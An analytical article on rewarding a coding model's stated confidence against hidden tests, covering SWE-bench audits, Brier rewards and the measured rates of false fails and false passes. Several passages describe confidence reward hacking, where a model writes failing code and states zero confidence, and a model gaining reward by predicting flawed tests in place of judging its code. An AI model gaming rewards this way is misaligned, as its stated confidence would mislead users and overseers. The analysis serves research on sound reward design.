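# Hidden tests as the ground truth for rewarding a coding model's assessment of its own work

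## How a self-assessment reward depends on hidden tests

Language models that write software usually end a task with a statement about their work, such as that the bug is gone, the change should be safe, or one case may still fail. Users rely on these statements when deciding which changes to read closely. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can also score the closing statement. A *self-assessment reward* depends on how well a model's statement about its own solution matches the outcome of a check.

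For code, the usual check is a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what the test's writer expected. These are called *hidden tests* when the model can't see them while it works. Somebody wrote them for another purpose, and they mistakenly reject some working code and accept some broken code. A model rewarded for assessments that match the test results learns to predict those results, including the wrong ones. How much this distorts its assessments depends on how often the tests are wrong, in which direction, and whether the model can predict the errors.

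### One training step

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In a bug report, or *issue*, a user shows that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". In a training step using this task, the model receives the issue and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. It reads and edits files to produce a *patch*, which is a list of changed lines, and then states a probability that the patch works, say 0.8. The training program adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs everything. The new test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression. The outcome y is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. The program scores the 0.8 against y and adjusts the model's weights based on that score, which is the only feedback the model receives.

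The adjustment often comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times (64 in that paper). Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean instead. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

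### Where the tasks and the tests come from

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, took such tasks from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, rather than writing them by hand. Contributors propose a change to a project there by opening a *pull request*, which the maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files. The changes to test files in each pull request became the hidden tests, and the remaining changes became the *gold patch*, the human-written fix that the dataset stores as its reference solution.

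The last filtering stage ran each candidate's tests once on the old code and once with the gold patch applied, and kept the task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. Tests that go from failing to passing are *fail-to-pass tests*, which check for the change the issue requested. Tests that pass both times are *pass-to-pass tests*, which check whether a patch breaks something else. A model's patch must pass every test of both types. A patch that cannot be applied counts as a failure, as does a test missing from the log.

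The median task in SWE-bench has 51 pass-to-pass tests and a single fail-to-pass test. So one test, written by someone who already had a particular fix, typically determines whether the issue counts as solved.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that collections built for training admit tasks by the same check. Passing it proves that at least one patch can earn the reward, but not whether other correct patches would earn it or wrong ones would be denied it. Finding out would require running a different correct fix and some plausible wrong ones, and the admission check runs neither.

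Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks from SWE-bench if their tests, run on the old code, stopped with an error about a missing import or attribute. Such an error suggests that the test calls a function created by the gold patch, whose name a reader of the issue could hardly guess. *SWE-Factory* (2025) labels tasks "error2pass" if their tests fail beforehand only because they cannot run, and argues for leaving these tasks out of benchmarks because they make models look weaker than they are. For SWE-bench Verified, a later subset, software engineers manually removed tasks with vague issues or overly restrictive tests, a step that *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) lists as the fourth stage of the subset's construction. All three filters look for tests that are too strict, and the automatic ones do not catch tests that are too lenient.

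### Why use hidden tests at all

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write that automatic checks of this kind are popular because they take little compute, they need no human annotation, and researchers have widely assumed that models would find them difficult to game. People cannot review every attempt when a training run produces tens of thousands of patches. A second language model can act as judge, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which such judges approved an answer consisting of a single colon. A test run at least provides hard-to-dispute evidence that the code ran and gave a certain output.

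Hiding the tests matters more for self-assessment than for ordinary code rewards. A model that could run the grading tests would know the outcome before assessing its work, so it would be rewarded for copying a result from a log. When the tests are hidden, the model has to judge its work from the issue, the code and any tests it writes itself. The drawback is that it must also guess what the hidden tests require.

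A verdict can be wrong in two ways. One is a *false fail*, a correct solution that the tests reject (papers call it a false negative). OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that an argument named `copy` has no effect. The hidden test requires the code to raise a deprecation warning when someone uses `copy`, and the warning must match exact wording that includes two version numbers. The contributors agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot read. A patch that made `copy` work would resolve the issue but fail the test. An *over-strict test* like this one requires a detail that the task never stated and nobody could reasonably infer.

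A *false pass* (a false positive) is a wrong solution that the tests accept. Zhang and colleagues give an example from pandas, a data-analysis library. A model's patch ignored an argument called `into` but passed every original test, and only an extra script revealed the error. The cause was a *low-coverage test*, one that checks too little of the requested behaviour. Below, a is the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and b is the share of wrong solutions that they accept.

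### Scoring the statement

With the simplest self-assessment reward, the model claims either that its patch works or that it does not, and it earns 1 if the claim matches the hidden test result and 0 otherwise. It maximizes its expected reward by claiming "works" whenever the patch is more likely than not to pass. It therefore makes the same claim for a patch with a 51% chance of passing as for one with a 99% chance, and a user cannot tell the two apart from the claim.

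A stated probability gives more information, provided it is *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the patches to which a calibrated model assigns a 0.8 probability of passing, about 80% pass. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measure calibration error by sorting statements into ten bins by stated confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

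To train for calibration they use the Brier score, a squared error that forecasters have used since 1950. The *Brier reward* is one minus that error. With c for the stated probability,

Brier reward = 1 − (c − y)².

The Brier reward is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the model's estimate of the chance that its code passes the hidden tests, and y is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. An estimate of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the tests pass and 0.36 if they fail. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward of the same form. If the reward were 1 − |c − y| instead and the true chance of a pass were 0.6, an estimate of 0.6 would earn 0.52 on average and an estimate of 1 would earn 0.6, so training would push the model to overstate its chances. Under the Brier reward, the true chance earns the most on average, and a rule with that property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

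A well-known flaw of using a Brier reward alone is that a model can most easily earn the maximum by writing code that is sure to fail and stating a zero chance of success. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it occurs in training on ordinary datasets when the reward scheme allows it. Damani and colleagues prevent it by adding a point for success, so that the total is y − (c − y)². They prove that a model then does best by giving the answer most likely to succeed, along with its true probability of success. However, *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) notes that under such a scheme, the lowest reward for a correct attempt is no higher than the highest reward for a wrong one. Both are 0, and both occur at a stated confidence of 0.

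Damani and colleagues trained models on question answering and mathematics, and "success" in their proof means matching an answer key. For a coding model, success means passing the hidden tests. The guarantee applies unchanged, so it covers how accurately the model forecasts the test result.

### What the model learns to state

Say a patch is correct with probability p, given everything the model knows. The tests can pass in two ways. The patch may be correct and escape a false fail, which has probability p(1 − a). Or it may be wrong and slip through, which has probability (1 − p)b. The chance of a pass, q, is the sum:

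q = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b = b + (1 − a − b)p.

The average Brier reward for stating c then works out as

q[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − q)[1 − c²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (c − q)².

Only the last term depends on the statement c, and it is zero when c = q. Reporting q therefore gives the highest average reward, and a model that reports p instead receives (q − p)² less on average.

Take a patch with an even chance of being correct, p = 0.5, and tests that reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 10% of wrong ones. Then q = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45. Saying 0.45 earns 0.7525 on average and saying 0.5 earns 0.75. The difference of 0.0025 is small, about a twentieth of the ordinary scatter in the reward from one attempt to the next, and a short training run might never pick it up. It grows towards the ends of the scale:

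| Chance that the code works (p) | Chance that the tests pass (q) | Average loss from stating p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.0006 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.0156 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.0400 |

With these error rates, the two probabilities agree only at p = 1/3, or in general at b/(a + b). Above that point the model earns more by understating p, and below it by overstating p, so the statements that earn the most all lie between 0.1 and 0.8. The distortion is largest when the model knows its code is right, since it then earns the most by saying 0.8.

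The yes-or-no reward is distorted in a similar way. The model should claim "works" only if q exceeds 0.5, which at these rates requires p above about 0.57. If a patch has a 55% chance of being correct, the model has a higher expected reward for claiming that it does not work.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same linear relationship for rewards on the code itself. They write the average reward as a linear function of the share of bad solutions, with the factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index, as its slope. In their idealised model of GRPO, if the index is positive, the coding model ends up writing correct code and errors in the verdicts only slow it down. If the index is zero, it learns nothing, and if the index is negative, it gets steadily worse. When they trained a small model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts, accuracy switched from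 rising to falling as the index passed zero, as predicted. Gupta and Joshi add that with a fixed training budget, random errors can also lower the final accuracy.

That result is reassuring for code rewards, but it doesn't extend to self-assessment. A code reward has to rank good patches above bad ones, and noisy tests still do that on average. A Brier reward trains the model to state a particular probability, and any error in the tests shifts that probability. Longer training doesn't help, because it only brings the model closer to 0.45. If a and b are the same for every task, the stated probabilities keep their order, and someone who knows both rates can calculate p from q. The claim about self-assessment rests on the algebra above rather than on measurement, since Rad and colleagues rewarded code and had no stated probabilities in their experiments.

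### Two questions behind one number

Unless the hidden tests are perfect, predicting whether they will pass is different from judging whether the code works. In the scikit-learn task, a model might fix the `copy` argument sensibly, suspect that the project's own fix took another route, and put the chance of a pass at 5%. That is an excellent forecast of the test run, but a user who reads it as a judgment of the code will throw away a good patch.

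Instructing the model to report whether the code *works* does not by itself remove the difficulty. The wording affects what the model reports at first, but the reward only compares the reported number with y. During training, a model that takes the instruction literally earns less reward than one that forecasts the test results, by an average of (q − p)² per statement.

It is also somewhat awkward to speak of a probability here, because, as Damani and colleagues concede in a footnote, the result of checking an answer is already settled once the model has given it, so the objective probability is 0 or 1. The stated probability reflects the uncertainty of a predictor with limited information. The 0.45 above, for example, describes a large set of patches that look alike to the model, of which 45% would pass. If the model learns to tell some of these patches apart, the best probabilities for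 it to state change, and it can do this partly by learning to tell good tests from bad ones.

### Random errors and persistent errors

Some wrong verdicts vary between runs. A test that depends on timing may fail on one run and pass on the next, and whoever runs the training can grade the same patch five times and take the majority verdict. A *persistent error* recurs each time the same solution is graded. The scikit-learn test fails a patch without the right warning text on every run, so repeated grading cannot average the error out.

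Gupta and Joshi make a related distinction between random and systematic errors. An error is random if, given correctness, it is unrelated to the task or the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. Under a self-assessment reward, a model can exploit an error just by predicting it, without having to trigger or avoid it.

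A made-up case shows how much reward a model can gain by recognizing which tasks have flawed tests. As before, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, but all the false fails now come from one-fifth of the tasks, whose tests reject every correct patch. With p at 0.5 on every task, q is 0.05 on the flawed tasks, where only incorrect patches can pass, and 0.55 on the others. The average is still 0.45, so a model that cannot tell the tasks apart should still state 0.45. A model that can tell them apart should state 0.05 on the flawed tasks and 0.55 on the rest, which increases its average reward by 0.04 per statement. That is sixteen times the gain from moving from 0.5 to 0.45. The code is equally good in both groups, so the extra reward comes from knowledge about the tests.

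GRPO makes this kind of learning easier than experience with code rewards would suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that tasks which their model never solved, and whose tests reject correct fixes, had almost no influence on training, because every attempt earned 0 and equal rewards give no signal. Under a Brier reward, the same tasks do give a signal. If four attempts all fail, with stated probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, they earn 0.19, 0.51, 0.75 and 0.91. The group mean is 0.59, so the update favours the two lower probabilities over the two higher ones, even if all four patches are correct. Adding a point for success changes nothing, since none of the four receives it. Zhang and colleagues rewarded only the code, so this too is an inference from the formulas, but it suggests that flawed tasks which do little harm when only code is rewarded could do much more when self-assessment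 is rewarded.

Whether a model can recognise such tasks is an empirical question. There is some evidence that the errors are unevenly distributed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that when models were trained on tests that were too lenient, the reward given to code with real bugs was concentrated on tasks that an analysis could identify in advance. But a model is in a worse position than an analyst looking for weak tests, because it never sees the tests and would have to find its clues in the issue and the surrounding code.

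## SWE-bench Verified: tests that reject correct fixes

Engineers have checked the tests of SWE-bench Verified by hand twice. They screened every task before the benchmark's release in 2024, and in 2026 they rechecked the tasks that a strong model kept failing. The results give some idea of how often hidden tests reject working code and what a model would learn from those rejections.

### The 2024 screening

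In 2024 OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could do software engineering on their own, but noticed that some failures came from badly posed tasks rather than weak models. It had 93 developers experienced in Python review a random 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how unfair its fail-to-pass tests were. If any of them gave a 2 or a 3, OpenAI dropped the task.

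The ratings followed OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. An issue gets a 1 if a reader has to fill in some blanks but can find a sensible interpretation, and a 2 if it is unclear what a successful solution would look like. Tests get a 1 if they miss only unusual solutions and a 2 if they may miss perfectly reasonable ones. OpenAI asked the developers to check carefully for tests that rely on a function name, variable name or error message that the gold patch introduced and the issue does not mention.

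The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Some tasks had both problems, and a few had others. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained. It accepted that this rule would probably discard some good tasks. The best score of GPT-4o, its leading model at the time, rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

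### The 2026 audit

By early 2026, the best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigates whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audits the 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every problem they reported.

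They found material defects in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing a particular implementation and so rejecting many working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for functionality missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. In an interview for Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* about how so many defects had survived the screening, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said that a flaw in a test is much easier to find when there is a strong model's best attempt to compare with it. The 2024 annotators had only the issue, the gold patch and the tests.

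These percentages describe tasks that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. Bad tests can cause such trouble, so they should be far more common among these tasks than elsewhere. The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the audit provides little evidence about the other 362. Some of those may also have over-strict tests that o3 passed because it made the same choices as the maintainers or remembered their fix.

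The share of flawed tasks is also not the same as a, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, because a narrow test may reject nearly every correct patch or only an occasional one. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of how researchers establish that a patch is right, makes the same distinction for another set of tests.

### Estimates for the whole set

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated a lower figure, with 5% to 10% of the whole set flawed. They based this on 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions to the public leaderboard had solved, of which they checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Their estimate assumes that tasks most submissions solve are sound.

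*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to judge all 500 tasks. Each judge read the issue and the tests, and a task was flagged if both concluded that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On a held-out set of tasks with known answers, the judges flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. In SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

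Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, all from the top 30 submissions. 61% passed. Loosened tests can also let wrong patches through, so this doesn't prove that 61% were correct. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failing patches passed.

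METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a much smaller study, suggests the opposite. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR did not choose the patches at random, and with so few issues, one more valid case would have doubled the rate. The maintainers were also deciding whether they would merge each patch, so they considered style as well as function. By that standard, they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, so a patch could work and still not count as valid. But the two studies' results are too far apart for this to resolve the disagreement, and neither study had maintainers judge only whether the failing code worked.

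### pylint-4551: an unmentioned function name

One of OpenAI's examples of a narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignores *type hints*, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. For an argument declared as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

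Suppose a model adds the missing step to the code that collects class attributes. It runs pyreverse on the user's example, sees the type in the diagram and states a probability of 0.9 that its patch works. The hidden test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the patch does not contain, so Python stops with an import error before running any tests. The model receives a Brier reward of 0.19, but would have received 0.99 for the same patch if it had stated a probability of 0.1.

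The function exists because of how the contributor chose to organize the code. According to the commit message in the thread of the GitHub issue *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, the contributor moved the logic into reusable functions in a file named `utils.py` and wrote tests for them. The contributor's code also labels a type as "Optional" when the default value is `None`, which the user had not requested. Jimenez and colleagues' automatic filter for import errors did not catch this task, and neither did three annotators whose instructions warned them about new function names.

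Training on this task could go in two directions. Suppose that a model makes four attempts, all of which give the user a correct diagram, and that one of them happens to match the maintainers' choices:

| Attempt | Stated probability | Tests | Brier reward | Reward with a point for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own function names | 0.9 | Fail | 0.19 | −0.81 |
| Own function names | 0.9 | Fail | 0.19 | −0.81 |
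| Own function names | 0.3 | Fail | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Maintainers' function names | 0.9 | Pass | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Group mean | | | 0.57 | −0.18 |

Under the Brier reward alone, GRPO reinforces the doubtful attempt almost as strongly as the lucky one and makes the two confident attempts less likely. With the added point for success (the last column, y − (c − y)²), the lucky attempt's reward is 1.17 above the mean and the doubtful one's is only 0.09 above it. Training then mostly teaches the model to guess the names the maintainers chose. Glaese described a similar problem with the benchmark's scores, which at the current level partly measure whether a model can "correctly guess how to name a specific function".

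These effects are inferred from the reward formulas, because OpenAI graded finished patches and did not train a model on them. It is harder to say how far the doubt would spread. The import error never appears in the model's context, so training can only link the low reward to things that do appear there, such as a request for a new feature or a patch that adds a function. Both are common in ordinary work, where no hidden test depends on the function's name, so a model trained this way may also express doubt about sound patches for real users.

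### sympy-18199: three issues behind one description

In the SymPy task, the model has better grounds for confidence. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` is meant to find a number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but a user noticed that the function does not return it. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the answer should include 0 because both 17 × 17 and 0⁵ are divisible by 17.

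A model can fix this by checking whether a is divisible by p and, if so, including 0 among the roots. It can confirm its answers for many values of a, n and p by direct multiplication. After that, a stated probability of 0.9 is, if anything, low. But the original pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, and the tests cover all three, while the task description contains only this one. The pull request also extended the function to composite moduli (non-prime values of p). OpenAI reports that models often implemented the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues. The model in this example would again earn 0.19.

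If the model responds by lowering its confidence, it does so after checking its answer about as well as anyone could. It learns to give less weight to its own checks, which are the best evidence it has on most tasks. If it instead tries to pass the hidden tests, it has to guess which other repairs the pull request contained. The issue contains no hint of them, so the most promising strategy is to fix every weakness it can find in the function. Someone who asked for one missing root would then have a much larger change to review.

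### The effect on an honest model

Aggarwal and Hu's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such tests distort measured confidence. The top 30 submissions made 3,510 attempts on the 117 flagged tasks, of which 31%, or about 1,090, passed the original tests. About 1,330 more passed the loosened tests. If all of these patches are correct, the original tests rejected 55% of the correct patches on the flagged tasks. Subtracting the 29% pass rate seen on the unflagged tasks, as a crude allowance for wrong patches that passed the loosened tests, lowers the share to about 40%. It would be lower still if the maintainers' judgments in METR's study were more accurate.

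Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, so that 90% of the patches it rates at 0.9 work, on flagged and unflagged tasks alike. If these false fails are the only errors in the tests, between 78% and 82% of those patches pass. Measured against the tests, the model will appear 8 to 12 points overconfident, and a self-assessment reward based on them will train it to lower its estimates accordingly.

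As with the made-up tasks earlier, the model could earn more reward by recognizing the flagged tasks. The top submissions solved 88% of the unflagged tasks on average, but only 31% of the flagged ones. For a model with these pass rates, stating 0.88 and 0.31 instead of 0.75 every time raises the average Brier reward by 0.058. Some of that gain would reflect real insight into difficulty, since flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap between the groups exceeds 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty. A model in training can't see the tests, so it could probably get only part of this gain.

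### Where ambiguity ends and unfairness begins

Engineers rarely get complete instructions, but a careful one who follows the conventions in neighbouring code often ends up close to what the maintainers would have written. Arguably, then, a test that depends on such conventions measures a useful skill, and a model that misses them deserves its low score. Brand and Denain allow for this when they say that the share of flawed tasks would be nearer 5% under a looser standard or with more reliance on repository conventions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, likewise distinguishes ambiguity that nearby code can resolve from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer.

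Some tests are fair even though they check behavior the issue doesn't mention. Brand and Denain counted one task as flawed because the issue mentioned only negative hours, while the tests also covered negative minutes. They were deliberately strict, to get an upper bound on flawed tasks. But an engineer fixing a bug with negative hours should think of minutes too, and a model that did not was overconfident.

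Aggarwal and Hu use a thought experiment to distinguish fair tests from over-strict ones. Several competent developers who work in the repository read the issue, without seeing the tests or the original fix, and each writes a correct solution. The tests are fair if all of those solutions would pass, even if the tests require a standard exception type or apply the same function to related inputs. They are over-strict if some reasonable correct solution would fail. Testing negative minutes is fair by this standard, but the SymPy tests are over-strict because a developer could not infer from any convention which other issues the same pull request had closed.

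The pylint task is slightly more debatable. The file `utils.py` already contained a function called `get_visibility`, so `get_annotation` fits the local style, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of it. But the convention only suggests a name for such a function if a developer writes one, and a developer could just as well put the logic elsewhere and produce the same diagram.

Following a codebase's existing conventions can even cause a fix to fail the hidden test. For example, a date-entry field in Django, a framework for building websites, crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the field already returned whatever the user had submitted. A developer who copied that behaviour would stop the crash but fail the test.

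Aggarwal and Hu's own count may be too high for a related reason. Their judges did not see the repository, so they could have flagged requirements that the surrounding code makes obvious. Nearly all the top submissions passed the few supposedly sound tasks that the judges flagged, which suggests that the expected choice was the natural one.

The usefulness of a model's self-assessment also depends on whose requirements the model is unsure about. The user who opened the pylint issue wanted "String" in the diagram, although Python's name for that type is `str`. A model might reasonably be unsure which label the user would prefer, and stating a lower probability is useful because the user can settle the question. Doubt about what a maintainer called a helper function doesn't help that user, who would be happy with any name. The hidden tests return 0 in both cases, so the reward trains the model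 to lower its stated probability equally for both.

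## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-smith: tests that accept wrong fixes

Low-coverage tests can reward a model for expressing confidence in broken code, even when it has noticed what is wrong, whereas over-strict tests train it to doubt code that works. The 2024 screening of SWE-bench Verified did not check for low-coverage tests, but several research groups have since looked for wrong patches among those the benchmark accepts.

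### How a wrong patch passes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that tests can have when a contributor writes them to confirm one particular fix. They can have *coverage gaps*, where they never run some of the affected code, and *semantic blind spots*, where they run the code but accept behaviour that is only superficially right.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an untested code path in a patch for seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. The issue asks that the curve-fitting function `PolyFit` handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. One agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The original test has missing values in both inputs, and the patch handles that case. If only x has a missing value, the user gets an error instead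 of a curve, but the test never runs the line that raises the error.

The main example in *SWE-ABS* is a blind spot, where a test runs the faulty line but with an input that cannot expose the fault. An issue asks Django to pass the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client through an environment variable. Python accepts only text as the value of such a variable, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches by leaderboard agents pass without the conversion, although they would fail for a password stored as a number.

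Some wrong patches pass for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a feature tested in another file and still pass. The program that parses the test logs also makes mistakes. In one Django task, it parsed the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Yu, Zhu and colleagues fixed the parser and found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the old version had counted as passes.

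### PatchDiff

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured how common wrong passes are among all 877 patches with which three agents had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first ran every test file in each project, not just the changed ones. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the gold patch passes. One changed how Django encodes session data and passed the tests for its own task, but failed an existing test of the function that decodes the data.

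They then used a tool they call PatchDiff to look for errors that none of the developers' tests would catch. It uses *differential testing*, which runs two versions of a program on the same input and compares the results. For each patch that isn't identical to the gold patch, PatchDiff finds functions that the project's tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It gives a language model both patches and up to ten of these functions, one at a time, and prompts it to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

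By this method, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch. Wang and colleagues read 77 of these patches alongside the issue, the project and the test results. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, based on extrapolating from the 22 and adding wrong patches that only the full set of developer tests had caught. The true rate would be higher if some of the undecided patches are also wrong.

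Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something that had worked. One comes from a SymPy task. A user had switched off automatic evaluation, created a point with the coordinates 1 and 2, and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The check for imaginary coordinates was faulty when evaluation was off, and the gold patch corrects it. An agent's patch instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The user's example now works, but SymPy also accepts points whose coordinates really are imaginary, a case the hidden tests don't cover.

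### Why different does not mean wrong

One of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge concerns matplotlib, a plotting library. A user could not save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, because pickle cannot store the canvas on which the figure is drawn. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to empty on loading, a common approach. The gold patch keeps the canvas accessible after loading. A test can easily distinguish the two patches, but it cannot settle which patches are acceptable, because it is unclear from the issue whether anyone needs the canvas after loading.

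Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty in *TESTJACK* by comparing sets of behaviour. The tests check part of what the task requires. The gold patch does everything the task requires, but it also includes some incidental choices by its author, and a patch can depart from those without being wrong. Some patches also do more than the gold patch. Wang and colleagues attribute 27.3% of the differences they examined to changes found only in the agent's patch, and 5.2% to changes found only in the gold patch. Extra changes can make a patch more robust, but they also caused 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

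An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* by Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), has the same problem in a simpler form. Three of its authors read 251 passing patches that an agent built on GPT-4 had written for the original SWE-bench. They accepted 76 as correct even though these solved the issue in an entirely different way from the gold patch. They attributed 31% of the passes to weak tests, but this includes nine patches that changed different files or functions from the gold patch. A fix in another place can be correct, so those nine would need a closer look. None of the agent's 112 passing patches in SWE-bench Verified fell into that group, and Aleithan and colleagues judged 14 of them incorrect and 11 incomplete.

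### Adding tests

A wrong patch can pass a task's tests and then fail when someone adds better ones. UTBoost uses GPT-4o to add tests to a task and flags the task if the gold patch and an agent's patch get different results. Two authors then reviewed each flagged case. They found insufficient tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the added tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches (15.7%) that had passed those tasks.

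SWE-ABS goes further, in two stages. It first finds the lines of code that affect the patch or depend on it, and has a model write tests for those that no test has run yet. It then has the model write variants of the gold patch that are meant to be subtly wrong. If a wrong variant passes the tests, the model writes another test to reject it, and if a variant turns out to be correct but fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the resulting tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked submissions and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

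The model's first set of added tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Further tests aimed at lines that had never run raised this to only 198, while tests written against wrong variants raised it to 251. This suggests that most of the faults the first set missed were in code that the tests did run. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, two authors classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as fixes that handled the main case but missed other conditions.

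Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. Yao and colleagues object that SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the gold patch, so it can still penalise choices that the task leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message.

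Their own tool, TESTJACK, starts from the issue. A model lists what the issue requires, identifies requirements that a passing patch may violate, and writes a test for each possible violation. A test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the agent's patch fails it. A second model then checks that the issue requires the tested behaviour, without using the gold patch as a source of requirements. This standard is closer to the question a user would ask, but it is likely to miss errors that the first model doesn't look for.

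Yao and colleagues ran a recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, twice on every task in SWE-bench Verified. It passed in 805 of the 1,000 runs, and TESTJACK refuted 61 of those passes, or 7.6%. Across five benchmarks and several models, TESTJACK refuted 34.4% of passes, so the tests in SWE-bench Verified are fairly good by comparison.

METR reports a much higher figure for the same benchmark, finding that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. But the maintainers' standard again covers style as well as function, so the figure is weak evidence of how many patches fail to work.

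### From wrong passes to the error rate b

These percentages are shares of passing patches. The effect on a self-assessment reward depends on b, the share of wrong patches that pass, and b can be quite different. A rough estimate is possible if every failing patch is counted as wrong:

| Patches for SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches judged wrong | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agent (Aleithan and colleagues) | 25 of 112 (22%) | 6% |
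| Three agents (Wang and colleagues) | About 96 of 877 (11%) | 13% |
| Top 30 submissions (Yu, Cao and colleagues) | 2,184 of 11,041 (20%) | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Yao and colleagues) | 61 of 805 (8%) | 24% |

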